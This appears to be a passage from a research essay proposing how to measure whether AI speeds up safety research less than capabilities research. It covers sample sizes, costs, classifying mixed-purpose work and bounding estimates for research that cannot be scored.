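Experts who don't know which model a researcher used should rate the results against a standard set in advance. Because raters may recognize AI writing, an editor could first put all the reports into the same style. The ratings can then be used to adjust the speed-up for quality. If researchers finish twice as many tasks with the new model but only 60% of their results are acceptable, compared with 80% before, they produce 1.5 times as much acceptable work.

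The study would need to be fairly large, because it compares two differences. With $n$ tasks in each of the four groups (two fields, two models) and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the logarithm of task times, the standard error of $\ln D$ is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ were 0.7 (an invented value), a study with fifty tasks per group that measured a $D$ of 0.75 would have a 95% range of about 0.51 to 1.11, which includes 1, so it couldn't show that safety was falling behind. For an 80% chance of detecting a $D$ of 0.75, the study would need about 186 tasks per group, or 744 in total. At eight hours per task and $150 an hour, participants would cost around $890,000.

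Asking experts beforehand how long each task should take, and correcting for their estimates, would reduce the unexplained variation. If that brought $\sigma$ down to 0.4, about 244 tasks would be enough and would cost roughly $290,000. METR's first trial of coding tools had 246 tasks, so a study of this size is practical. A single company could easily afford it, but several companies and nonprofits would have to take part to provide enough safety researchers.

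The study also has to be repeated with each major model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Tasks that are difficult today may be trivial for the next model, and published tasks can end up in its training data. Each time, organisers could reuse a secret third of the tasks for comparison and replace the rest with tasks from current projects.

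Short tasks still miss choices that play out over months, such as which project to start. The comments on one of Redwood Research's posts also call the share of work done by AI a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. They suggest asking instead how much faster each researcher would have to work (serial labour), or how many more researchers the team would need (parallel labour), to match the gain from AI. For alignment problems whose steps must happen in order, ten more researchers may help much less than one who thinks twice as fast, so a survey alongside the trial should ask about both.

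### Work that serves both aims

A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can help one team prevent deception and another raise scores in mathematics. In a company with many such projects, how people label them can change $D$ more than AI does. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 5 work only on safety, 80 work only on capabilities, and 15 do work that serves both. The 5 safety researchers become 1.5 times as productive, and the other 95 become twice as productive. If the 15 count as capabilities staff, $D$ is 0.75, but if they count as safety staff, the average speed-up in safety is 1.875 and $D$ is 0.94.

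Reporting mixed work as a third group avoids this and lets readers assign it as they like. It also helps to track who uses the results. If a safety team builds software for running experiments with agents and the capabilities teams adopt it a month later, the speed-up in the safety team's records overstates how much the software helped safety relative to capabilities. A company could at least see how often this happens by recording who uses each major tool after six months.

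### Progress that nobody can score

Leaving unscorable research out of the study would make safety look better than it is. In the example with 40% and 80% scorable work, looking only at scorable tasks gives a $D$ of 1 when the true figure is 0.68. One solution is to report a range. If AI doesn't speed up unscorable work at all in either field, the speed-ups are 1.36 for safety and 2.14 for capabilities, and $D$ is 0.64. If it speeds up that work as much as the rest, $D$ is 1. The study would then report that $D$ is between 0.64 and 1, and the width of the range would show how much the result depends on work nobody can measure.

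Expert judgement can narrow the range somewhat. Several alignment theorists could independently rate arguments written with different models, without knowing which model was used for each. If their ratings agree hardly better than chance, they can't support an estimate of speed-up. Stronger agreement would be more encouraging, but it could also reflect shared blind spots, so the theorists should reassess the arguments a year or two later and count how many they still consider right.
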